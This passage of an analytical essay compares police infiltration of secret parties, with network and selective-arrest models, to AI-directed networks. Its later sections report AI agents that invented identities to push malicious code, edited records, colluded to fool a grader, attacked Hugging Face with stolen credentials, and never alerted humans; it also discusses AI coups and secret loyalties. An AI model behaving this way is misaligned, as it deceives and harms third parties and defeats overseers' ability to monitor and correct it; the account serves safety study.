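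The sample of agents is biased too. It includes only agents who were publicly identified, most of them because of a defector, a historian or a revolution. None of the organizations exposed an agent through its own security arrangements alone. The table would omit an agent whose handlers stayed loyal and whose files stayed closed, along with any organization that seemed free of agents because he was never exposed. The Greek police have never claimed to have had an agent in 17 November, but this is weak evidence that they had none, because successful agents leave no public record. Historians therefore cannot use the known cases to estimate what share of secret organizations had an agent at the top, or how long the average agent lasted.

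The bias also makes Russia look exceptional. In 1917 its entire political police force lost power at once, and the force's enemies searched the surviving files for agents' names. Nothing similar has happened in the United States or Britain. Klehr and Haynes note that the FBI is still processing its SOLO files from after 1965. MI5 gave Kenova further material on Stakeknife only in 2025, nine years into the inquiry. Its director general apologized for the delay but denied that anyone had withheld the files on purpose. The Okhrana may have placed more agents than its Western counterparts, but part of the apparent difference arises because historians have been able to count the Okhrana's agents.

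## What formal models say about secrecy and infiltration

Arithmetic can show what affects an agent's chances of reaching the top of a secret organization, even without a reliable set of cases to count. Economists and mathematicians have also modelled how such an organization should be structured. Most of their models assume that the police work by catching members, but the Okhrana got some of its best results from members it left free.

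### The chance of an agent on a committee

Suppose that a share p of a party's members are police agents and that the party fills a committee of n seats by lot. Each seat goes to an honest member with probability 1 − p, and all n seats do with probability (1 − p)^n, so the committee contains at least one agent with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one member in ten is an agent, as among the SRs in Paris before the war, and the committee has seven seats, like the one the Bolsheviks elected in Prague, the probability is 52 per cent.

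The chance that a group includes an agent depends heavily on the group's size and on the share of agents in the party. With one agent for every 375 members, the rough estimate for the RSDLP in 1907, a committee of seven would have a 2 per cent chance of including one. With one in ten, a meeting of 18 people would have an 85 per cent chance and would include about two agents on average. Historians have identified two agents among the 18 people at the Prague conference. One in ten is at the top of the plausible range for the Bolsheviks by then, but if agents were that common, chance alone could explain the presence of two.

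Splitting a party into separate groups limits what each agent can learn, but it does not remove the risk of infiltration. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of being an agent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of four seven-member committees contains an agent.

No party picks its committee members at random. Vetting should make an agent less likely than an ordinary member to get a seat, but police help makes him more likely to get one.

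### Selective arrest

The police can raise the share of agents among a party's leaders without recruiting anyone new. They arrest an agent's honest colleagues and rivals and leave him free to take their places, a practice known as selective arrest. An example, again with purely illustrative numbers, is a party of 100 members, five of them agents, in which the police arrest half of the honest members and none of the agents each year.

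| Years | Honest members still free | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 24 | 5 | 17% |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 30% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 46% |

If agents start as a share a of the members, and each year the police arrest a fraction q of the honest members but spare the agents, the agents' share after k years is a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^k). This share grows even if the police have no plan to promote anyone.

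A real party replaces the members it loses. If the party in the example fills every vacancy and one newcomer in twenty is an agent, agents make up only 12 per cent of the membership after three years. But they still make up 30 per cent of the members who have served all three years, and a party tends to choose its leaders from such veterans. A committee of seven drawn by lot from them would have a 91 per cent chance of including an agent. Lenin wanted leaders who had learned to evade the police, and the obvious evidence of that skill was a long period without arrest, which anyone would also expect of an agent.

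In Cliff's figures for leading Bolsheviks who returned to Russia from abroad, the two known agents were about one in ten of the group at first and half of those still free after a year. That change is far larger than in the first year of the example, which suggests the effect could be strong, although the group is tiny and some of the others may have been undiscovered agents.

Selective arrest raises the agents' share only if agents outlast honest members, and most of the Okhrana's secret agents served for less than two years. If 30 per cent of the agents in the example left each year, their share after three years would be 13 per cent instead of 30. If they left as fast as the police arrested everyone else, it would stay at 5 per cent. Selective arrest therefore favoured the few agents who kept their nerve and their comrades' trust.

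Even in a party with no police agents, long survival is a poor guide to loyalty. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist who studies terrorist organizations, argues that their longest-surviving members tend to be less committed to the ideology and less likely to volunteer for the most dangerous missions. Middlemen who handle money or supplies run fewer risks than fighters, so they too tend to be less committed. A party that promotes survivors may fill its upper ranks with cautious people as well as agents, and a cautious, weakly committed person is a good candidate for the police to recruit.

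### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose that 10 of a party's 100 members are agents, and that the party suspects 80 per cent of the agents and 10 per cent of the honest members, or eight agents and nine honest people. Only 47 per cent of the suspects are agents, although an agent is eight times as likely as an honest member to be suspected. If agents were 1 per cent of the members, only about 7 per cent of the suspects would be agents.

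On the first set of numbers, a party that killed all 17 suspects would kill nine honest members and eight agents. If it instead quietly stopped giving the suspects names and addresses, it could make much less use of the nine honest members, but only two agents would remain among the 83 members it still trusted.

A second accusation makes agents much easier to identify if it is independent of the first. On average, 6.4 of the ten agents and 0.9 of the 90 honest members would attract suspicion twice, so 88 per cent of those suspected twice would be agents. If two accusers heard the same rumour from one source, their accusations count as one. Bukharin's and Troyanovsky's warnings concerned different arrests and were at least partly independent.

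Strict secrecy makes it harder to combine warnings in this way. If two members each had a friend arrested but are forbidden to discuss their work with each other, they cannot notice that the same man knew about both friends. They have to report to the centre, even though the agent may be there.

The assumption that 80 per cent of agents attract suspicion is also generous, given the Okhrana's precautions. If those precautions made agents no more likely than anyone else to be suspected, only 10 per cent of suspects would be agents, and suspicion would not help the party identify them.

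### Balancing secrecy against communication

An organization whose members never communicate is hard to detect but cannot act as a group. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, look for the best compromise. They treat the organization as a graph, in which each point is a member and each line joins two members who communicate directly, and consider every arrangement that leaves nobody completely cut off.

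*On the Construction of Covert Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2017) explains how the model measures efficiency and secrecy. Efficiency depends on how many steps a message has to take between each pair of members, and is highest when everyone can speak to everyone else directly. Secrecy is the fraction of the network that stays hidden when the police catch a member, averaged over all the members they might catch. The 2008 working paper of the same title by Lindelauf and his co-authors treats the choice as a bargain between the two aims. It applies a standard rule from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which here selects the network with the highest product of secrecy and efficiency.

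If every member is equally likely to be caught, the best structure is either a "star" or a "complete" network. In a star, one central member communicates with all the others, who have no contact among themselves. In a complete network, everyone communicates with everyone. Which is better depends on how likely the police are to detect a link between two people.

In an organization of seven people, for example, a message between any two outer members of a star takes two steps, so the star's efficiency is 0.58, compared with 1 for the complete network. The table assumes that the police catch one member at random and then detect each of his links with the probability in the first column.

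| Chance of detecting a link | Star: secrecy | Star: secrecy × efficiency | Complete: secrecy | Complete: secrecy × efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In a complete network every member is in contact with every other, while in a star all contact goes through one central member. The extra contacts in a complete network reduce secrecy only slightly when links are hard to detect, so its members can communicate freely. As links become easier to detect, those contacts expose more people. On these measures, the star is better once the police have more than an even chance of detecting a link, whatever the size of the organization.

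Because the Okhrana was watching them, the Bolsheviks had good reason to act as if their links were easy to detect. Lenin's 1902 rule that only one person in each circle should be in direct contact with the committee makes each circle something like a star network. The model supports this rule as a defence against the threat Lenin had in mind.

The police are more likely to catch the member at the centre of a star than anyone else, because so many messages lead to him. When Lindelauf and colleagues let a member's risk depend on his place in the flow of information, both extremes lose their advantage. If the organization cares about average performance, the best structures are a ring with some extra links, or a wheel, which is a ring whose members also communicate with a hub. If it cares about the worst case, the best structures look roughly like the sails of a windmill, with small groups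 joined at a common centre. The working paper calls the best structures in this version of the model "cellular-like". The compromise also depends on how much the organization values secrecy relative to efficiency.

In some later game-theoretic models, a defender has too few resources to protect a whole network from attack. The defender does best with a core whose members all communicate with each other and a thinly connected periphery. This is close to Lenin's dozen professional revolutionaries with a crowd of helpers around them.

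### Who should hold information about whom

Lindelauf and his colleagues assume that the members all want the same thing, whereas *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) assumes that they may cheat each other. Criminals cannot take a partner to court, so they need some other reason to trust him. A member can earn a colleague's trust by giving him damaging information about himself, which the colleague can use to punish him if he cheats. But if the police catch the colleague, they get the information too. The best arrangement sustains the most cooperation after allowing for these losses.

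In the model, the best structure can be either a hierarchy or a system of cells. In the hierarchy, one person holds information about everyone else. In the simplest kind of cell, two people hold information about each other and nobody else knows about either of them. The hierarchy is better when one person is much less likely than the others to be caught, and cells are better when everyone runs about the same risk. If the police are very effective, it may be best for nobody to hold information about the others, even though the members will then trust each other less.

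The leader's safety matters because a member can be exposed when the police catch whoever holds his secrets. Suppose the police have a 20 per cent chance of catching each ordinary member. A member who exchanges secrets with another ordinary member runs a 36 per cent risk of exposure, because the police may catch either of them. If he instead gives his secrets to a leader whom the police have only a 5 per cent chance of catching, his risk is 24 per cent. By this reasoning, Lenin, safe in Kraków, was a good person to hold the party's secrets.

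Inside Russia, the same reasoning pointed to Malinovsky. The party could see that the police kept failing to imprison him, but it could not tell whether they were unable to catch him or were sparing him because he was their agent. Under the model, an organization should give its most dangerous information to someone with such a record. If that person is an agent, the 24 per cent figure is badly wrong, because everyone who confides in him is certain to be exposed.

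Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider how the police should spread their efforts, given that the criminals will reorganize in response. Police who visibly leave one member alone encourage the others to confide in him. But if they leave him alone too obviously, the others may guess why, a risk the Okhrana took care to avoid with Malinovsky.

### Why leaders keep records

Many secret organizations keep paperwork that would be useful to the police. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, gives the Red Brigades in Italy, the Basque group ETA and al-Qaeda as examples. Some leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Indonesia, made members report their travel expenses to check for corruption. Two senior men in al-Qaeda, Abu Hafs al-Masri and Abu Khabab, apparently feuded for years over reporting requirements, airfare refunds and accounting for the organization's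 property, according to a passage by Shapiro and his co-author David Siegel reprinted in Washington Monthly.

Shapiro's explanation is that leaders need to control people who disagree with them. Those who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Local cells of the RSDLP carried out revenge attacks that Marxist theory could not justify, and Lenin complained that people recruited for military work kept pressing for it at the wrong time. Underground members also receive different information than their leaders do, and their isolation can make them value action for its own sake.

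In Shapiro's basic model, a leader knows which target would best serve the cause, but the operative who will carry out the attack does not. The leader can send the operative a message, but this makes it more likely that the government will detect the plot and the attack will fail. The operative then chooses a target, and his preference differs from the leader's by a fixed amount, d. The leader wants the attack to come as close as possible to the ideal target. Shapiro thinks leaders in an underground movement usually know more than their subordinates, whereas economists more often assume the reverse.

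In a simplified version of the model, the leader's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual target and the ideal one. Without a message, the operative aims at the average of the possible targets, shifted by d, the gap between his preferences and the leader's. The leader's expected loss is then the variance of the ideal target plus d². If the leader tells him the ideal target and he believes it, the loss falls to d². A message is therefore worth more risk when the political situation is more uncertain. Disagreement also makes the message less believable, because a leader who expects the operative to miss by d in one direction is tempted to exaggerate by d in the other. To reduce d, the leader has to check what operatives do and punish those who disobey, which requires still more communication and record-keeping.

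Shapiro later expanded the argument in a book, *The Terrorist's Dilemma*. In a review, Marone (2014) lists four factors that determine how hard it is to combine secrecy with control: how much leaders and members disagree, how carefully the group has to choose its targets, how uncertain members are about what will help the cause, and how much pressure the government applies. Security also conflicts with the efficient use of money. In *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel model leaders who have to pass funds through middlemen they cannot watch closely. Greedy middlemen skim some of the money, which helps explain why fighters in apparently wealthy organizations are often short of funds.

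The book's evidence is broader than that for most such models. Shapiro used 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups and found disputes over control and paperwork in many of them. He argues that memoirists tend to leave out quarrels and boring administrative details, so such problems were probably more common than the memoirs show. He also examined records of al-Qaeda in Iraq that American-led forces captured in 2007, after he had developed the theory. These records are a good test because he could not have fitted the theory to them, but they are not a random sample of the group's papers. One of his case studies compares the SRs, the RSDLP and the anarchists in Russia, but it ends in 1909, before Malinovsky became an agent.

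The Provisional IRA fits Shapiro's trade-off between security and control less well. According to Marone, Shapiro concedes that the IRA's reorganization between 1976 and 1979, which included the move to cells, made it more secure and efficient without a large loss of control. Shapiro replies that the IRA had adopted "new organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone asks what counts as such technology, and whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro thinks. But the reforms also created the internal security unit in which the British agent Stakeknife worked. They may simply have moved the risk from ordinary members to the people who checked them, where the damage was much harder to see.

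Shapiro's model is about disobedient members, but it also applies to agents. Malinovsky's aims differed from Lenin's because the police paid him, and Lenin could have learned this only by monitoring him. To find an agent, a party needs a record of who knew about each person the police arrested. That record would be extremely useful to the police, and the party's most trusted leaders, such as Malinovsky, would see it first.

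### Trust that existed beforehand

All of these models assume that somebody chooses the organization's structure. Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Georg Simmel also described secret societies as deliberate constructions that tend towards hierarchy. Another sociologist, Bonnie Erickson, disagreed in *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981), which compared published accounts of six secret societies, including the prisoners' underground in Auschwitz, the White Lotus rebels in China and an American crime family. She found that people in serious danger recruited those they already trusted, so the pattern of earlier relationships shaped the society more than anyone's design did.

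Six cases cannot establish a general rule, but Erickson's finding fits 17 November and the IRA in South Armagh. Lenin could write rules for factory circles, but he had to recruit their members from people who worked in the same factory and already knew one another. The rule that members of different circles should remain strangers was hard to apply in a small town or a colony of exiles.

Old friendships protect a group much better against strangers than against friends who have changed sides, as most of the Okhrana's best agents had. The first calculation would therefore have to change for a group of relatives, because an agent is less likely to get in, but if the police turn one member, he can probably identify all the others.

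Studies of real covert networks give the design models some support. When Lindelauf and his co-authors applied their framework to the people behind the 2002 Bali bombing, they could explain most aspects of the network, though they had to extend the theory because some contacts were much riskier than others. The Daily Star describes a study of emails at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, in which a researcher named Aven compared three honest projects with three corrupt ones. In the corrupt projects, a small, relatively well-informed clique communicated with people who had no ties to each other. This is close to the star that Lindelauf and his colleagues recommend when links are easy to detect. Besides secrecy, the structure had the advantages that isolated people were less likely to blow the whistle and that the clique could play them off against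 each other. An agent at the centre of a secret party would benefit in the same way.

Other research has found no single best structure. Waniek and colleagues describe a dataset compiled by Kilberg, who classified more than 240 terrorist networks by structure and function and looked for links to conditions such as a country's wealth and political rights. Crossley, a sociologist, writes that real networks vary with their circumstances and their strategies for staying secret, although early researchers tended to expect the need to avoid detection to produce particular structures. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, argue that competition explains the structure of criminal groups. In their account, criminals accept a boss when rivals could easily enter their trade, because a boss can enforce an agreement to keep prices up. Where few rivals could enter, criminals organize more equally,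 because a boss is not worth the risk that he will enrich himself at their expense.

A researcher who looks at a finished network often cannot tell why it took its shape. A star-shaped network, in which every member is linked only to one central person, may be a precaution against the police, a group of friends around someone popular, or a way for a boss to keep control. The data also come mostly from investigations, so the best-hidden members are the most likely to be missing.

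### An agent who rises

In Lindelauf's model, the police catch a member wherever he happens to be. An agent, however, can try to move to a better position, and this can reverse the ranking of the structures. With seven people again, an agent in a random position knows an average of 1.7 comrades in a star and two in a ring, where each member communicates only with the two beside him, so the star looks slightly safer. But if the agent can work his way to the centre of the star, he knows all six comrades, while in the ring he still knows only two. The ring is only slightly slower, since a message takes two steps on average instead of 1.7. However, Lenin wanted a leader who could see the whole organization, which a ring does not provide.

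Even a ring protects its members less if they change positions, because an agent who moves as often as Malinovsky did still knows his contacts from each earlier post. A party that limits what each job reveals also has to consider what one person has learned over his career.

Waniek and colleagues consider how leaders can hide from police network analysis. Investigators often assume that the person with the most contacts, or the shortest paths to everyone else, is the leader. The leaders could lower their ranking by getting their followers to communicate more with each other, but finding the best links to add is, in general, too hard to compute efficiently. They do better to build the network from scratch around an inner circle of "captains", who pass on the leaders' influence. Every captain is then certain to look more important than any leader. This hides the leaders from someone who sees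 only the pattern of contacts, but it fails if one of the captains is a police agent, because he knows who the leaders are.

*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) reports that networks which balance secrecy and information hold up well when the authorities capture their best-connected members. After an arrest, the remaining members know that something has gone wrong, and they can change their addresses and replace the missing person. When the police protect an agent and leave him in place, the members keep working and sending him information.

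Mistrust also makes a party less efficient, which the measures of Lindelauf and his colleagues leave out. Efficiency in their model depends on the distance between members, and a message between two people who suspect each other counts the same as one between friends. The police can spread mistrust deliberately, as Vissarionov hoped to do in 1911 when he recommended constant shadowing. In the earlier example of a party with ten agents among its 100 members, if police rumours raise the share of honest members under suspicion from 10 to 30 per cent, the party has 35 suspects instead of 17, and only 23 per cent of them are agents. If the party stops confiding in all 35, it loses the full use of 27 honest people. If it ignores the suspicions because so many seem worthless, the eight agents it had rightly suspected are safe.

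## Whether an AI-directed network would have the same weakness

An AI system could direct people, other AI systems or both. Nobody has publicly identified a secret political organization that took its orders from an AI, so no case is directly comparable to Malinovsky's. The closest evidence is from July 2026, when AI agents being tested in two places took part in attacks that nobody had asked for. AI agents are programs that use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to work through tasks in many steps, and they can operate a computer. Researchers have also experimented with small groups of AI agents in which one member is faulty or hostile. Beyond this evidence there are only arguments, many of which rely on analogies with human organizations.

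### People who take orders from an AI

The police could arrest an AI's human recruits as easily as the Tsarist police arrested Lenin's. The Okhrana won most of its best informers by offering prisoners freedom and a salary, and the same offer would tempt someone who got his instructions from an AI. It might tempt him more if he had only exchanged messages with a machine, because he would not have to betray a brother or an old friend. Ties of family and neighbourhood seem to have protected 17 November and the IRA in South Armagh from informers.

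An AI could, however, limit what an informer could reveal. It could keep the names to itself and deal with each person separately, without an organizer in Malinovsky's position. Suppose it has 100 recruits, five of them informers. If everyone works alone, the informers can describe only their own tasks. If the work needs teams of four and each informer is in a different team, together they can identify 15 of the 95 honest recruits.

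This advantage shrinks if the AI needs human organizers. If it chose them for their results and for staying out of prison, selective arrest would favour informers as it did among the Bolsheviks.

An AI could also check its recruits more thoroughly than Lenin did. It could list everyone who had known about each arrested recruit before the arrest, which the 1914 commission never did, and keep the list secret. But the list would be useless if the police made no arrests, and the FBI made none based on the Childs brothers' reports.

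Recruits would find it hard to tell the AI from a police officer pretending to be the AI. Bolsheviks who had met Lenin knew his face and voice, while a person who receives typed instructions has much less evidence of who sent them. The AI would have the same trouble with a recruit whose phone was in police hands. A digital signature shows that two messages came from someone with the same secret key, but not who has the key now. Burtsev and the Okhrana deceived each other by letter, and an organization whose members never met its leader would always be vulnerable to this kind of deception.

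An AI's messages would probably leave more records than the revolutionaries' letters did. A recruit's conversation with an AI passes through his phone, a communications network and the computer that runs the model, and each may keep a copy. If a company runs the model, its staff may be able to read the AI's reasoning as well. The organization could use its own machines instead, but somebody would have to buy, house and repair them, and the police could arrest that person. Nobody has tested these arguments on a real AI-directed network.

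### The maintainer who refused

In one recent incident, an AI agent tried to deceive a stranger into cooperating. The *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a computer-security challenge. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and most of these were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project.

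The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The maintainer was a target of deception, not a knowing accomplice, so the refusal is weak evidence of how many people would agree to work for an AI. It is better evidence about false identities. The Okhrana needed staged escapes and sham prosecutions to give its informers a convincing past, whereas the AI agent made up several people within a few days. Malinovsky could not have returned under a new identity. But the invented supporters had no history with the maintainer, who caught the malicious code despite their recommendations.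 A party that vouches for newcomers by reputation has nothing comparable to the code to inspect.

AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. According to the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

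One agent in the test left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An outsider who wanted to mislead these agents could have left the same kind of message.

### Doing without accomplices

A powerful enough AI might not need human recruits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators now rely on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. They argue that AI systems able to do this work would let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such help. That would leave fewer people who could refuse, talk or sell information.

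This argument has some historical support, because insiders such as Bakai and Lopukhin helped expose several of the best-hidden police agents. If AI systems did the work of both the secret organization and the police, each side would have fewer potential defectors.

But Davidson and his co-authors write about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects most likely to attempt a coup, and such people already control institutions and computers. An illegal party would have to rent, steal or hide its computing power, and its suppliers could inform on it even if it had no other human help.

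Plotters who replaced their accomplices with an AI would also have to trust it a great deal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to rely on the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Lenin misjudged one member of a committee of seven, but a leader who had replaced the committee with copies of one AI would be relying on a single judgement about all of them. *AI-enabled coups* also warns about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would be the closest machine equivalent of Malinovsky.

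### The OpenAI agents

AI agents directed one another on a large scale in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store.

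Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Most of the work was about ways to fool the program that would mark their tests. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the marking worked.

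Most of the other 500 agents did not refuse to take part. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined. At most 53 of them did not, so some 450 of the agents that never took part must have been outside this group. Some of those 450 had already finished, since agents with small budgets (limits on how much work they could do) were ending their runs on 9 July. The investigators do not give a breakdown of the rest.

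Only one agent is reported to have refused any part in the attack, after recognizing another agent's activity as malicious. A second agent avoided interfering with Hugging Face's running machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Many others recognized that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

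None of the agents informed on the others. A search of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, much as Bukharin and Troyanovsky had taken their complaint to the body on which Malinovsky sat.

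Among seven hundred human participants, somebody would probably have gone to the police. But the comparison with the Okhrana's informers is unfair in one respect, because no case officer approached these AI agents or offered them a safe way to report. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other models, or the same models instructed to report wrongdoing, might behave differently.

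### Copies in place of comrades

An AI agent has no debts and does not fear exile to Siberia, so the Okhrana's usual inducements would not work on it. The OpenAI agents had something like private interests, though, since each had its own test to pass. Some hesitated when others asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have decided to go ahead.

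Wijk and colleagues found many such sacrifices and only a few explicit trades. They noticed no agents that took the others' help while withholding their own work. An outsider might therefore have found it hard to recruit an agent by offering to solve its task, and easier to pose as a coordinator and ask for sacrifices. An agent that agreed would have removed itself, with much the same result as a selective arrest.

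Copies also share their weaknesses. If seven people each have a 10 per cent chance of giving in to some approach, and decide independently, the chance that at least one gives in is 52 per cent, as it was for the committee of seven drawn by lot. If the seven are identical copies that always respond alike, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them give in and a 90 per cent chance that none does. The average number who give in is 0.7 in both cases.

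Real AI agents fall between these extremes, because each has received different messages and done different work. One copy can refuse something that hundreds of others accept. But the OpenAI agents did share at least one serious mistake. They had read in a paper about ExploitGym that the marking program would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they worked out a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed this check would catch them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

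The mistake spread easily because newcomers read about the supposed check on the board. Someone who wanted to mislead the whole group would have needed only one plausible false belief, whereas the Okhrana had to recruit its informers one at a time.

### Leaders and inspectors

Agents that had something to offer gained influence on the message board. About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer told its founder that it had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes and research. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received work that originated with it. Another agent, JAN183411, became an important coordinator of the attack after it made the main technical breakthrough.

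Malinovsky rose in a similar way, by being useful and available when the party was short of capable people. An infiltrator who could supply good results, as the police did for Malinovsky, would probably have gained influence on the board too, though no one is known to have tried.

These coordinators were less dangerous as holders of secrets than Malinovsky was, because any agent on the board could read what the others posted there. An infiltrator in the lowest position could have learned almost as much as a coordinator, though he could not have given as many orders. The coordinators did matter to the work. Investigators identified eleven important ones in the attack, and activity fell sharply after all of them had stopped early on 12 July. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, for unknown reasons, and the attack had produced little useful information about the marking,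 so the loss of the coordinators may have been only part of the cause.

Experiments can separate such causes better, though with much smaller groups. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues introduced mistakes into agents' responses and measured how much performance fell in groups with different structures. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports drops of 5.5 per cent in a hierarchy and of 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in two other structures. Huang's team also let agents challenge each other's output and added an inspector to review it. These measures recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the errors that faulty agents had made.

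A hierarchy probably does well because somebody above the faulty member can correct him, but this helps little if the faulty member is at the top. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a study of malicious agents that hide their intentions, calls a central coordinator a single point of failure. It notes that groups without one tend to be more robust but harder to coordinate.

More members and more links between them can also help a group cope when members fail at random, as *ResMAS* (2026) found in tests. But random failure is a poor model of infiltration, because the extra links that let honest agents correct mistakes also let a hostile agent reach more of the group. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, describes research in which hostile information spread from a few compromised agents to a wider system over several rounds of conversation. The survey therefore treats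 the choice of who talks to whom as a security decision, much as Lindelauf and his co-authors do for human networks.

Cutting those links might hurt AI agents more than people. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language-model agents in a game where players harvest apples but have to leave enough trees for later. Human groups recovered better from every disruption the researchers introduced, and left more apples and trees. When the AI agents could not communicate, their results got sharply worse as the scenarios became harder. Strict compartmentation would take away that communication, although newer models may need it less.

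All of these experiments measure whether a group still does its job, and an informer might not impair that work at all. Judged by his party work, Malinovsky would have ranked among the best deputies. The 96.4 per cent recovery rate applies to mistakes that another agent could see in the output, so it does not cover an agent that did excellent work and sent a copy to the police.

An inspector can also be biased in favour of the agents it inspects. Wijk and his colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One reviewer described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because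 the agent responsible had got the approval of the others on the board.

The reviewers' error differed from Lenin's because they had no career or faction to defend, but they too gave a suspect the benefit of the doubt. The investigators saw no specific sign that the reviewers were lying, but say they might not have noticed. A network that used the same model for its members and its inspectors would risk both leniency and lying. Using a different model as inspector might reduce these risks, but it would put an outsider in the position Stakeknife held in the IRA.

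### The cost of suspicion

The OpenAI agents at first trusted almost everyone they met on the board. They were excited to discover it and shared their findings freely. Later, one agent suspected that somebody reckless or malicious had altered a shared file. On 13 July another admitted that it had accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action nobody wanted.

Some agents responded by signing their messages with digital keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The scheme also relied on whatever name an agent claimed when it first published its key. It could show that the same agent was still writing, but not whether that agent was loyal. Malinovsky always wrote as himself, so a signature would have made his letters to Lenin look more trustworthy.

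Acting on suspicion should do much less damage to a network of AI agents than to a party of people. A party that stops trusting its suspects loses the full use of honest members it took years to train. An AI leader could shut down every suspect copy and start new ones, though it would lose whatever the old copies had learned and not written down. This might solve the problem if the fault was in one copy's instructions or in messages it had received, but the new copies would still have any fault that was in the model.

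Selective arrest also works less well when members are easy to replace, because it depends on experienced people being scarce. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, after the agents' traffic had caused an outage. It started new runs the next day, and within about a day some of the new agents were leaving messages for each other again. They found a similar solution without veterans to lead them, because they were the same model in the same situation.

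Selective arrest could still work where long service brings influence. On the OpenAI board, agents with large budgets lasted longest, and some became coordinators. OpenAI set those budgets and could stop any agent. An authority with those powers could spare the agents it had altered and stop their rivals. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it would have had little reason to, since it could stop all the agents.

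### What the record revealed

OpenAI's records were far more complete than the Okhrana's. Investigators had 1.2 million entries from the message board and the transcripts of about 1,300 agents. They sampled 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent.

The transcripts also contained the agents' reasoning, a kind of record historians lack for Malinovsky. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the marking program or access to it. Twenty-five were acting on a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced the agent.

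The agents had tried to falsify these records, and in at least 96 transcripts they made a command or its result look different from what had really happened. The cases investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but investigators could have missed more skilful ones. Many agents also wanted to delete evidence from earlier in their runs, but there is no sign that any of them changed the real transcripts. The records suggest that the agents mostly wanted to fool the marking program and seldom thought about human readers.

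A full record did not lead to quick detection. The attack on Hugging Face ran for more than two days, while the agents discussed it on a board that OpenAI could have read. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. The outside investigators arrived at the end of the month. A network designed to stay hidden would also try to keep fewer records and would not invite outsiders to read them.

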